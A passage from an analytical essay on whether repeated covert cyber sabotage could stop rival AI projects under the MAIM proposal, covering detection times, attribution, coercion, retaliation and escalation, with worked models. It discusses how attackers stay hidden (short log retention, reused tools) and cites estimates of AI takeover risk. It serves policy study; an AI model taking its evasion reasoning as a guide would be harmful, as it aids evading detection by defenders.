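*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the latest figures, from intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median time before anyone detected the intruder was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans working undercover in IT jobs. Intruders using one backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. In 52 per cent of cases the organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43 per cent a year earlier.

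An attacker who struck every three weeks would be discovered before the second attack if the intrusion stayed hidden for 14 days, but could carry out five or six attacks in 122 days. These figures are a weak guide to what an elite intelligence agency could manage. They include only intrusions that were eventually found, so they may leave out the best operations. They also combine spies with criminals, many of whom reveal themselves by demanding money. Some operations that were eventually exposed lasted much longer. Stuxnet was discovered about 31 months after its first known appearance, and the alleged operation in Xi'an lasted 27 months.

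There is also a bias in the other direction. Repeated sabotage gives the victim more reasons to investigate than spying does, because a spy tries to leave everything working. An agency that could watch a data centre for years might be discovered much sooner once it began breaking things.

Investigators may also find that the evidence has been deleted. Kutscher warns that many organisations keep their activity records for only 90 days. If attacks came every three weeks, such an organisation would have lost its records of the first attack by the time of the sixth, and could no longer tell how the intruder got in. This would protect an attacker that reused its tools, but only if the rival did not keep its records for longer.

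### Whether attribution matters

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence worked partly because a state under attack would know whom to strike back at, and that MAIM lacks such clear attribution. They argue that advanced AI might imitate another country's coding style and habits, and that an attack by a swarm of AI systems might have no identifiable operator. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so it can deter a developer even without attribution.

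MAIM does not seem to need attribution to deter a developer from beginning a dangerous project, just as a company will avoid building on a flood plain without knowing which river will flood. Once attacks begin, though, they will change the rival's behaviour only if the rival recognises them as sabotage, which the designer of a hidden fault is trying to prevent. The early attacks that Hendrycks and Khoja intend as warnings will fail if the rival blames bad engineering and simply hires better engineers.

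A rival that recognised sabotage would eventually work out an anonymous attacker's demand if its systems failed whenever AI was running the research and recovered whenever people took over. But a pattern clear enough to convey a demand also narrows the list of suspects, since few governments would have the motive, the skill and such close knowledge of the project. Each attack also gives investigators another chance to find a mistake that identifies the attacker.

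This also weakens Wildeford and Delaney's objection. Attribution is hardest when there has been only one attack, and imitating another country convincingly for a year is harder than doing it once. In a long campaign, the rival will probably form an opinion about who is responsible and act on it, even without proof. If several states have reasons to attack, that opinion may be wrong. A rival that wants to give in also needs to know whose demands to meet, and an attacker cannot easily tell it while staying secret.

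### What the attacker can see

Before each new attack, the attacker has to judge whether the last one worked, whether the rival has moved its work elsewhere, and how close the rival is to a dangerous capability.

The damage at Natanz was hard to establish, even though the attackers had intercepted communications and the inspectors had cameras. Accounts differ on when the operation had its greatest success. Sanger's sources told him that a new version of Stuxnet disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning within a week of Obama's decision in the summer of 2010 to continue the attacks. The inspection reports suggest that Iran had already lost about 1,000 by the end of January 2010, and they show more cascades running that autumn than in the first half of the year. The sources may have got the date wrong, or the machines may have stopped and restarted between inspections.

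Estimates of the delay also differ. The Obama administration internally put it at 18 months to two years, while Iran's uranium production suggests closer to two months. The administration had a motive to rate the operation highly, because it wanted to persuade Israel that bombing was unnecessary. Sceptics inside the government thought Iran had recovered quickly. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger added that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built much better centrifuges if left alone.

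An AI project would be harder to assess, because no international inspectors count its chips or test its models. An attack that shuts down the rival's computers may also prevent the attacker from monitoring them. If the data centre stays offline, the project may have stopped or continued somewhere else. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined developer to move its training to other facilities, and perhaps to spread it over many sites.

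It is even harder for the attacker to judge how close the rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but unreliable measures of progress. Better algorithms may matter as much, and satellite images reveal little about them. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, on which it had spent far less than American developers did on comparable models. Arnold adds that progress may come in sudden spurts and in many laboratories at once.

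Arnold distinguishes two errors. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, it misses a new kind of model and does nothing. He is mainly concerned with the decision to attack at all, but in a campaign the attacker faces the same decision every few weeks.

An attacker may continue a campaign after the rival has given up its most dangerous research, because the rival's data centres could stay busy with ordinary customers and their electricity use would look the same. The attacker may also stop too soon, because the rival has a strong incentive to look more badly damaged than it is. Arnold expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress, and a rival under repeated attack could do this by leaving a ruined site idle.

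The exposure formula also applies to the attacker's errors in judging the damage. Suppose the attacker reviews the evidence after each attack and has a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that the project has stopped. If the attacker ends the campaign the first time this happens, the chance of ending it too soon within seventeen reviews is 58 per cent. Requiring two such conclusions in a row would cut this to about 4 per cent, but the attacker would then carry out at least one unnecessary attack when the project really has stopped. The improvement is smaller if the same deception misleads the attacker in both reviews.

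Getting better information usually requires more spying, which has its own risks. If the attacker made one extra intrusion after each attack to check the results, and each intrusion had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the risk of exposure over seventeen attacks would rise from 58 to about 83 per cent. Arnold also points out that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it, so the rival may not believe that the intruder only wanted to look.

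Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear sudden breakthroughs even without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to agree on inspections. An attack made in error would also do less harm in a campaign of small disruptions than in a missile strike, since it might delay the rival by only weeks. But the longer the attacks go on, the more the rival has to gain from hiding its work, much as Iran shut out the inspectors after the bombing of June 2025.

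## Forcing a rival to stop, and how a campaign could end

An attacker who could keep a rival's project idle would not need the rival to agree to anything. Doing so would take about 17 well-timed disruptions a year, which few attackers could sustain. A weaker campaign would slow the project, but the project would stop for good only if the people in charge decided to give it up.

### Brute force, deterrence and compellence

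Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons, distinguished brute force from coercion in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An attacker using brute force takes what they want whether or not the victim agrees, while one using coercion threatens harm to make the victim hand it over. A burglar who drills open a safe uses brute force. A robber who makes the owner open it uses coercion, which works only if the owner understands the demand and believes that obeying will end the danger.

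Schelling also divided coercion into deterrence and compellence, a word he coined. Deterrence means persuading someone not to start something. The deterrer makes a threat and waits, perhaps for ever, and if the other side does nothing, nobody has to admit to backing down. Compellence means getting someone to stop or undo what they are already doing. The compeller usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side acts. The demand needs a deadline, because otherwise it is easy to put off, and it has to specify how much compliance is enough. Giving in is also visible and humiliating, so Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence.

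MAIM is a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. If a rival goes ahead anyway, deterrence has failed, and attacks that cannot halt the project become compellence, an attempt to pressure the rival into stopping. A government could drift into this without choosing it. It might set out to wreck a project, find after five attacks that the rival has lost ten weeks and is recovering faster each time, and start hoping that the rival will give up.

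### What the rival needs to know and believe

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan asked whether cyberattacks could meet the traditional requirements for coercion. The victim has to understand the threat, believe it, expect to lose more by resisting than by giving in, and trust that giving in will end the harm. A rival whose AI project has been sabotaged has reason to believe the threat, because it has already suffered the attacks, but sabotage has trouble meeting the other three requirements.

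No state could comply by a set deadline with a demand to stop building superintelligence, because nobody knows which experiments would count. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is useful. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes the same point about Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. But in both examples, a cautious state can stay safe by avoiding anything close to what might provoke a response. A state that is already under attack has to know what would make the attacks end, and reducing its AI work might never be enough.

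To make a demand, the attacker also has to identify itself, which conflicts with the secrecy that protects it. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "signaling paradox", in which revealing a cyber capability to frighten an opponent helps the opponent remove the weakness behind it. For example, an attacker that proves it can reach a rival's training run also shows the rival where to look for the weakness.

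Criminals get round part of this problem. Ransomware gangs make demands under invented names, and companies pay them. The victim doesn't need to know who the gang is, only that it can end the harm. A state could try the same, but its demand would reveal much more about it than a request for money does. In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace attacked Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Their demand that Sony drop the film pointed to North Korea from the start. Sony cancelled the release after the hackers threatened violence against cinemas, not more hacking. The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the cancellation, and Sony reversed its decision within a week of making it.

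A government could instead admit the attacks privately to the rival's leaders while denying them in public. The rival could then give in without public humiliation, but it would also have a confession it could publish or use to justify retaliation.

The attacker's promise to stop may be the hardest part of a deal to end the campaign. The attacker cannot show that it has removed every hidden route into the rival's systems, and the rival cannot check. Large training runs can also fail without sabotage, so the first serious fault after a deal would look like a broken promise. If several states have been attacking, none of them can promise on behalf of the others.

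The rival also has to worry about what the attacker will do with its own AI. Delaney considers how the United States might assure China that it would not use superintelligence to force regime change. One idea is for the specifications of American models to forbid them from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block anyone who tries to build a new model without that rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. Other promises would offer little assurance, because a country with total dominance would no longer feel the international pressure that normally makes states keep their word.

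### Abecassis's seven conditions

In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence, based partly on *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND. The middle column below summarises his assessment. The last column applies each condition to a campaign already under way, where the attacker wants the rival to stop, not just hold back.

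| Condition | Abecassis on MAIM | Once a campaign has begun |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because AI research becomes automated in small steps | A rival that has given in can resume in small steps |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | Doubtful, because even developers cannot predict what their models will be able to do | The attacker has to confirm that work has stopped |
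| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | Weak, because the original proposal never defined it precisely | A clear demand helps to identify the attacker |
| The deterrer is able to carry out the threat | Able to delay, probably not to prevent | The rival knows from experience how much each attack costs it |
| The deterrer is willing to carry it out | Uncertain for open attacks, though starting small may help | The attacker has shown willingness, at least for small attacks |
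| The threatened cost exceeds the expected gain | Probably not | Still probably not, and less so as the rival nears its goal |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Perhaps, since leaders often avoid risk, but fear could make them reckless | Anger at the attacks may make concession harder |

A campaign is more convincing than a bare threat mainly because it shows that the attacker is willing to act. It may be less convincing about how much damage the attacker can do. After six attacks, each of which took three weeks to recover from, a government knows roughly what the seventh will do, while a government that has never been sabotaged can imagine something devastating.

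Abecassis sees a circular problem in monitoring. MAIM's designers hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening things it can see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but he says this kind of blackmail appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it.

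Abecassis also doubts there would be time to react. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people, and Abecassis finds it plausible that such research could produce a decisive advantage before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years. A campaign of three-week disruptions would have time to operate if it took a year, but hardly any if it took a month.

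Abecassis's main conclusion is that the attacker would have to add punishment to denial. Denial makes an aim unachievable, while punishment threatens enough harm that the aim isn't worth pursuing even if it can be achieved. Strategists often regard denial as more stable, because a state that only blocks an aim threatens nothing else. But denial has to make failure almost certain, and sabotage probably only causes delay. Abecassis thinks delay alone is too weak to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. Adding punishment would mean threatening things far beyond the AI project.

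This may underrate delay in a close race. If two projects are three months apart, delaying the leader by four months changes who wins, so for the leader the delay amounts to denial. But it also makes giving in less attractive to the leader, which would be conceding to the state about to overtake it.

### When giving in costs as much as resisting

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to halt its AI development. A state that halts loses essentially as much as one that suffers a successful attack, because both lose the programme. If the attacks might fail, the state does better to carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection.

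An invented example shows how much depends on what the attacker offers in return. Suppose one of two projects is certain to reach superintelligence unless both stop. The rival values getting there first at 100, and the attacker getting there first at −100. If both stop, the outcome is worth 0. Carrying on under attack costs the rival an extra 10 in repairs and security. If *q* is the rival's chance of finishing first despite the attacks, carrying on is worth:

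100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) − 10 = 200*q* − 110

If the attacker demands that the rival stop alone, giving in is worth −100, and the rival should do it only if *q* is below 5 per cent. If the attacker offers to stop as well, and the rival believes it, giving in is worth 0 and makes sense if *q* is below 55 per cent. Tripling the penalty for carrying on, from 10 to 30, raises the first threshold only to 15 per cent. With these numbers, an attacker gains far more by offering to stop its own project than by making its attacks more damaging.

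The rival's beliefs about safety matter as much. If it decides that even its own superintelligence would be too hard to control for finishing first to be worth anything, it should accept a mutual stop at any value of *q*. An attacker may therefore achieve more by giving the rival evidence that the technology endangers its builder than by disrupting its work again.

Delaney expects an attacker to offer something of this kind. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own work. He gives the United States about a 60 per cent chance of then backing down. He multiplies this by a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect disempowerment and a 60 per cent chance that it then attacks, and gets about 25 per cent for the whole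 sequence. The odds for cyberattacks alone should be lower.

Coercion also gets harder with each attack. A rival gives in only to avoid harm that is still to come, and each attack leaves the attacker with less to threaten. In the earlier example of a rival that learns, the first five attacks caused ten of the 15 weeks of delay that the attacker could ever cause. Unless the attacker had found a new way in, it could then threaten only five more weeks, a third of what it could threaten at the start.

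In reply to the RAND objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if the rival never gives in. Graduated attacks show that the attacker is willing to go further. The rival has to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. If the attacker ties its threats to especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, the rival may choose safer ones. If the rival protects its project, refuses to talk and carries on, other states can be surer of its intentions before they consider harsher measures.

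The point about safer methods is the most persuasive, because a rival that is allowed to keep its project if people stay in charge of the research gives up much less than one that has to close it. The rival still gives up a great deal if automated research would put it ahead, and outsiders could hardly tell whether people were really in charge.

The argument about intentions is weaker. Any sensible developer would protect itself after the thefts and break-ins of 2026, so better security is poor evidence of hostile intent. Wasting the rival's resources will slow it down, but that is different from persuading it to stop.

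### The record of cyber coercion

States have been attacking one another's computers for decades, which provides some evidence of how often such attacks change a government's mind. Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyber power alone was of limited use for coercion but could add to other kinds of pressure. They thought states were likely to succeed only by wearing an opponent down, denying it something it needed or disabling its leadership and command systems, and that campaigns meant to punish or intimidate were less promising. Their conclusions somewhat favor sabotage of AI projects, which aims to wear down and deny, but not the broader punishment that Abecassis thinks MAIM would need.

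Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness counted cases in *Cyber Strategy* (2018). They collected 192 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and sorted them by purpose:

- Disruption, such as defacing websites or flooding them with traffic.
- Espionage, to steal information or prepare for later operations.
- Degradation, which damages or destroys systems, as Stuxnet did.

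They found that the victim made an observable concession in 11 cases, or just under 6 per cent. They concluded that cyber operations mostly supplement diplomatic, economic and military pressure and rarely work on their own.

The 6 per cent figure may understate or overstate how often hacking wins concessions. Many of the operations were spying and involved no demand, so the success rate among real attempts at coercion may have been higher. Secret concessions would also be missing from the data. But some governments may have conceded because of sanctions or troops, with the hacking making no difference. The figure also can't be applied separately to each attack in a campaign, because a government that has endured sixteen attacks is probably one that does not give in to them. If the chances were independent, seventeen attacks would produce at least one concession about 63 per cent of the time,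 but the real rate is probably lower.

None of these operations involved anything like superintelligence, which both sides might think would decide their survival. A government with that much at stake would resist harder than one defending a website or a trade policy. It might also be more willing to talk if it thought the alternative was a race that could kill everybody.

Bahrami and colleagues find a similar pattern in war. Cyberattacks have helped armies mainly when the attacker was already much stronger, as Russia was in Georgia in 2008, and other forces decided the outcome. Ukraine was closer to Russia in strength, and it recovered quickly when Russia tried to cripple its communications and energy networks in 2022. The United States and China are even more closely matched. The American defence department conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that cyber capabilities deter little when states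 hold them in reserve or use them in isolation.

Bahrami and her co-authors nevertheless think AI is about to change this. They blame the poor record on human limits, such as how quickly analysts can find targets and how many operations a team can run at once. They propose comparing how fast an attacker can cause damage with how fast the victim can repair it. If AI makes the attacker faster, the damage becomes permanent in practice, even though each effect is reversible on its own.

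In the tempo model, a complete halt requires the same condition, that each disruption begins as the last one ends. If an attacker could meet it, the campaign would no longer need the rival's consent and would change from coercion back to brute force. But the rival would also be using AI to speed up repairs, and a well-funded AI developer is probably among the quickest organisations to do so.

### Gains without a concession

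Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think concessions are the wrong thing to look for. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), they argue that states in cyberspace are always in contact, because their networks are connected and new weaknesses keep appearing. A state that waits to deter or coerce loses ground to one that keeps exploiting its opponents' weaknesses and fixing its own. China, for example, gained a great deal from years of stealing industrial secrets without ever demanding them. Each theft was too small to start a war, but together the thefts shifted economic power. The three scholars' ideas influenced US Cyber Command, which adopted an approach called persistent engagement in 2018.

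On this view, a saboteur of AI projects delays the rival by a few weeks whenever it can. It doesn't need to reveal itself, make a demand or promise anything, and the rival's leaders never have to decide whether to give in. This removes the conflict between staying secret and making demands. This view also fits Stuxnet better than coercion does. The United States was openly demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, but the attackers attached no demand to the worm.

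The theory fits AI sabotage less well in one respect, because it describes a competition without an end, in which a state can make up tomorrow for what it lost today. Advocates of AI sabotage fear a competition that does end, because a rival that reaches superintelligence may put itself beyond further attack. Small gains then matter only if together they delay that point for long enough, and if somebody uses the time well.

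Valeriano and his co-authors might also object that gains from theft last longer than gains from sabotage. A state that steals a design keeps it, but a three-week delay is worth less each time the rival finds a way to work faster.

### Concession and verified agreement

The simplest ending is that the rival stops because the campaign has made continuing no longer worthwhile. The rival may want to hide this, and Delaney suggests that a government could say it stopped because of its own safety worries. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would make that explanation believable. An attacker that wants a concession should therefore probably not claim publicly to have forced it.

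A quiet concession is hard to rely on, however. The poor visibility described in AI Frontiers lasts beyond the attacks, so the attacker would have to keep spying to check that the project had not moved elsewhere. The rival would still have its staff, chips and copies of its models. Another developer might also continue the rival's work.

A verified agreement deals with some of these problems by binding the attacker too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. They make verification central because the parties would not trust each other.

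Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote AI 2027 and later the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, described a similar deal in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. His team estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Verification equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion, and then add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects. The team gives such a deal only a 5 to 20 per cent chance.

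Commentators disagree about whether sabotage makes an agreement more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the ability to disable each other's projects would provide one and let them enforce the agreement later. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest essay for Kokotajlo's organisation, acknowledges that if the United States were better at sabotaging Chinese data centres, China would do worse without a deal and have more reason to want one, but worries that the United States would then find racing more attractive and that both sides would feel less secure. Each year of hostile chip production also makes a deal harder to verify, because there are more chips to find.

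Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other, but their officials were in constant contact about supplies and invasions, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project. The comparison suggests that governments can work together while spying on each other. It is weaker evidence that they can do so during sabotage, since the Soviet Union was copying the bomb project rather than trying to disrupt it.

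Barnett and Scher describe how a standoff based on sabotage could gradually become something safer. The standoff's stability depends on how visible AI development is, how easily it can be disrupted, and how long a breakout would take. A breakout is a secret advance beyond the level of AI that both sides tolerate. If a government needs eight weeks to notice a breakout and four more to disrupt it, any breakout that takes less than twelve weeks will succeed.

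Monitoring shortens the first of these delays. The Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, is a precedent for such monitoring. Governments could also slow a breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. An early ban on building data centres in bunkers or submarines would keep projects visible. With enough of these measures, the standoff would come close to the international "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher prefer.

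They also ask whether repeated sabotage would remain possible, since improved defences on each side might leave no usable methods. If that happened, the standoff would collapse unless inspections had already replaced it. Governments would therefore do best to negotiate while their attacks still worked. If an agreement breaks down, Kokotajlo's team wants countries to destroy the data centres built while it was in force, so that the race does not resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

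### Using the time gained

An attacker could also manage without a concession if it had a good use for the delay. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety. Under Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort.

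Marsh's version of Plan B, also called "burn the lead", explicitly includes sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate. The United States would build the most capable AI it could still control, then stop advancing and use that AI to work on alignment, the problem of making more powerful systems do what people intend.

Delaying one project by three years would take 52 successful three-week disruptions, or about 78 if the rival learned from the attacks and the attacker had to keep finding new ways in. The attacker would need a separate campaign against every other project that was close behind. Sabotage might not have to provide the full three years, because export controls and the United States' existing lead would provide part of that time.

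A year might not be enough to solve alignment. Kokotajlo expects it to take longer, and is not sure that even ten years would be enough. He is more hopeful if a very large number of trustworthy AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, do the research for a few years. An attacker that gained time before its own AI could do such research would make less progress each month.

The plan also requires the attacker to stop when its lead is greatest. A government that had spent years attacking its rivals would face pressure to use that lead to win, and the rivals would expect it to. Marsh adds that leaders could cite the rivalry as a reason to keep the best models to themselves and escape oversight. Marsh thinks the risk of catastrophe under a cooperative Plan A is roughly half that under Plan B, partly because nobody knows how Plan B would end. The United States might impose its will on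 the world, hand control to AI systems it did not fully trust, or strike a late deal on worse terms. China might escalate before any of that happened.

### Exhaustion, resilience and war

A campaign may end because the attacker runs out of ways into the rival's systems, a new government loses interest, or the agency involved needs its specialists for other work. The rival is then left with better security than if it had never been attacked, and with a reason to hide its work. The rival could also give up, since companies answer to investors and a project that misses every target may lose its funding. This seems much less likely once a government regards the project as vital to national survival.

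An attacker might have a better reason to stop if it no longer needs to prevent the rival from succeeding. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, so that arriving second would not be a disaster. Their proposal draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear standoff more stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

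A state can build resilience without making demands, acting in secret or getting its rival's consent, and it can do so while a campaign or a negotiation is under way. How much resilience helps depends on what the state fears. It might protect a country against a rival that had a powerful AI under control and used it aggressively. It would do much less against a superintelligence that nobody controlled, and a government that feared such a system would still want every project to stop, including its own. If that government could neither persuade its rival nor slow it down enough, it might turn from computer attacks to bombing, and the campaign would end in war.

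## Retaliation and escalation under repeated attack

A rival under repeated attack does not have to choose between holding out and giving in. It can also hit back, in three broad ways:

- Retaliation in kind, in which the rival sabotages the attacker's own AI projects.
- Retaliation elsewhere, against something that has little to do with AI, such as the attacker's banks, its imports or one of its allies.
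- Escalation to physical force, from arson at a data centre to missile strikes.

In a race, the rival benefits from sabotaging the attacker's AI project in return, because this slows the attacker down too. An attack on banks can only make the attacker suffer more for continuing its campaign. Physical force could both slow the attacker's project and make continuing the campaign more harmful to it, but either side might respond with more force.

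A campaign gives the rival time to prepare its retaliation. Suppose the rival needs six months to get into the attacker's systems, and attacks come every 12 weeks. If it recognises the first attack as sabotage, it is ready to retaliate in kind about two weeks after the third. In the meantime it can choose economic targets, consult allies, move its air defences and decide how many more outages it will tolerate.

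If a single attack ended the project for good, the rival would have to respond with whatever means it already had. It might still want revenge, but retaliation could no longer save the project. During a campaign, retaliation might prevent the next attack. Officials who favour retaliation can also argue for it more easily after five outages than after one, because they no longer have to persuade colleagues that more will follow.

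### When both sides sabotage each other

Suppose the attacker has 20 weeks of work left on its own project and the rival has 32. A project that loses three weeks in every 12 runs at 75 per cent of its normal speed, and one that loses three weeks in every six runs at 50 per cent.

| Attacker's speed | Rival's speed | Attacker finishes | Rival finishes | Attacker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | week 20 | week 32 | 12 weeks |
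| 100% | 75% | week 20 | week 42.7 | 22.7 weeks |
| 75% | 75% | week 26.7 | week 42.7 | 16 weeks |
| 50% | 75% | week 40 | week 42.7 | 2.7 weeks |

If the rival retaliates just as effectively, the attacker loses some of what it gained, but its lead is still four weeks longer than if neither side had attacked. Equal sabotage favours whoever is ahead, because the project with more work left undergoes more attacks. A leading state could therefore benefit from mutual sabotage even against an equally capable opponent.

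The attacker would do badly against a rival that was better at sabotage. If the rival strikes twice as often as the attacker, the attacker's lead almost disappears, and if the rival holds the attacker below about 47 per cent of normal speed, the rival finishes first. Both could also lose to a third developer that nobody attacked. In the last row of the table, such a developer with 38 weeks of work left would finish before either of them.

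Some states have little to fear from retaliation in kind. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. Russia also has no leading project for the Americans to sabotage in return, so they would have to retaliate against other targets or not at all.

An attacker that fears superintelligence no matter who builds it cares about when the first project finishes, which is week 20 without retaliation and week 40 in the last row. The rival's retaliation would therefore add more delay than the attacker's own campaign. But the attacker could get the same delay by pausing its own project, with no hacking and much less risk. The extra weeks also may not make anyone safer, because a developer that has lost ten weeks to sabotage might test its models less to catch up.

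In the tabletop exercises that David Abecassis describes for MIRI, secret sabotage slowed both the American and the Chinese project but halted neither. He calls this dynamic stable. If he is right, the two sides might sabotage each other for a long time without going to war or stopping either project.

War games can turn up moves that planners had not thought of, but they are a poor way to measure how likely an outcome is. The results reflect the organisers' assumptions about sabotage, and the players know that nobody will die if they miscalculate. The number of games is also small. If each game had a one in ten chance of ending in war, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of ten games did.

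*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises that RAND runs, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an AI crisis and they recommend an American response. These exercises could show how officials might reason about one decision, but they are less suited to showing what two governments would do after the tenth attack.

### Iran's attacks on banks and Saudi Aramco

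The best-known case of possible retaliation for cyber sabotage followed Stuxnet. On 15 August 2012, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Oil production continued, but the company took more than a week to restore its main office network.

From September 2012, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic almost every week, which kept customers from logging in. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards. According to the indictment, the attacks began on a small scale in December 2011 and lasted until mid-2013. They affected 46 companies on at least 176 days, and the victims spent tens of millions of dollars responding.

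Many accounts treat both operations as revenge for Stuxnet. A leaked NSA briefing from April 2013 partly supports this, describing the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. But "activities" is vague, and Iran had other grievances. Swift, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, cut off Iranian banks in March 2012 to comply with sanctions, so American banks were an obvious target for someone angry about sanctions. The hackers said they were protesting against an online film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad.

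The motive for the Aramco attack is even less clear. In April 2012 someone had wiped computers in Iran's oil industry, and the NSA thought Iran had learned from it. The group that claimed responsibility for the Aramco attack blamed Saudi policy in countries such as Syria and Bahrain. Iran may have wanted to answer the April attack, punish a regional enemy, warn the United States, or do all three.

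After Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, Iran attacked private companies and an American partner, which were easier to reach than American nuclear plants. Revenge may have been only one motive among several, but a government whose AI projects were under attack could choose its targets the same way, and the attacker would then have to defend its whole economy. Iran kept up the bank attacks for months, so the United States faced a campaign too.

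The United States reportedly decided against striking the hackers' network in Iran and instead asked roughly 120 other countries to help block the traffic. The exchange did not lead to war at the time, although the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026 over the nuclear programme that Stuxnet had attacked.

### Why cyberattacks seldom lead to war

Iran and the United States were not unusual in stopping short of force. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider presented Americans with hypothetical attacks on the United States, varying the means and the damage. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other kinds of attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable.

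Schneider found similar restraint among experts in war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Players usually held back their cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun, and they seldom escalated in response to the other side's cyberattacks.

Governments sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Hacking can also draw a violent response. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend.

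Borghard and Lonergan offer an explanation for why cyberattacks tend not to escalate in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A government that wants to answer a cyberattack with a bigger one often can't, because getting access to a suitable target takes so long. Cyberattacks also have uncertain and usually limited effects, so they rarely do enough harm to justify a military response.

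A campaign weakens both parts of this explanation. It gives the rival months to gain access, and damage too small to justify force after the first attack might justify it after the fifteenth. Kreps and Schneider asked about separate attacks, and there is no good evidence on how people would feel about the latest in a long series.

More importantly, none of this evidence concerns a victim that thought its survival was at stake. The American banks lost money, and Iran in 2010 was years away from a bomb. A government that believed the next few months would decide whether another country permanently dominated it might not care much whether the attacks came by computer or by missile. The restraint that researchers have observed may come from the nature of cyberattacks or from low stakes, and the past cases don't show which.

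Even if the stakes were the same, past restraint would offer an attacker only limited reassurance. If none of the 192 operations in Valeriano, Jensen and Maness's data had led the victim to use force, the risk per operation could still be up to about 1.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the cumulative risk would be about 23 per cent over the 17 successful attacks needed to halt one project for a year, and more than half over the 52 needed for a three-year delay. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower, but the past record alone could not rule them out.

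### Deterring the saboteur

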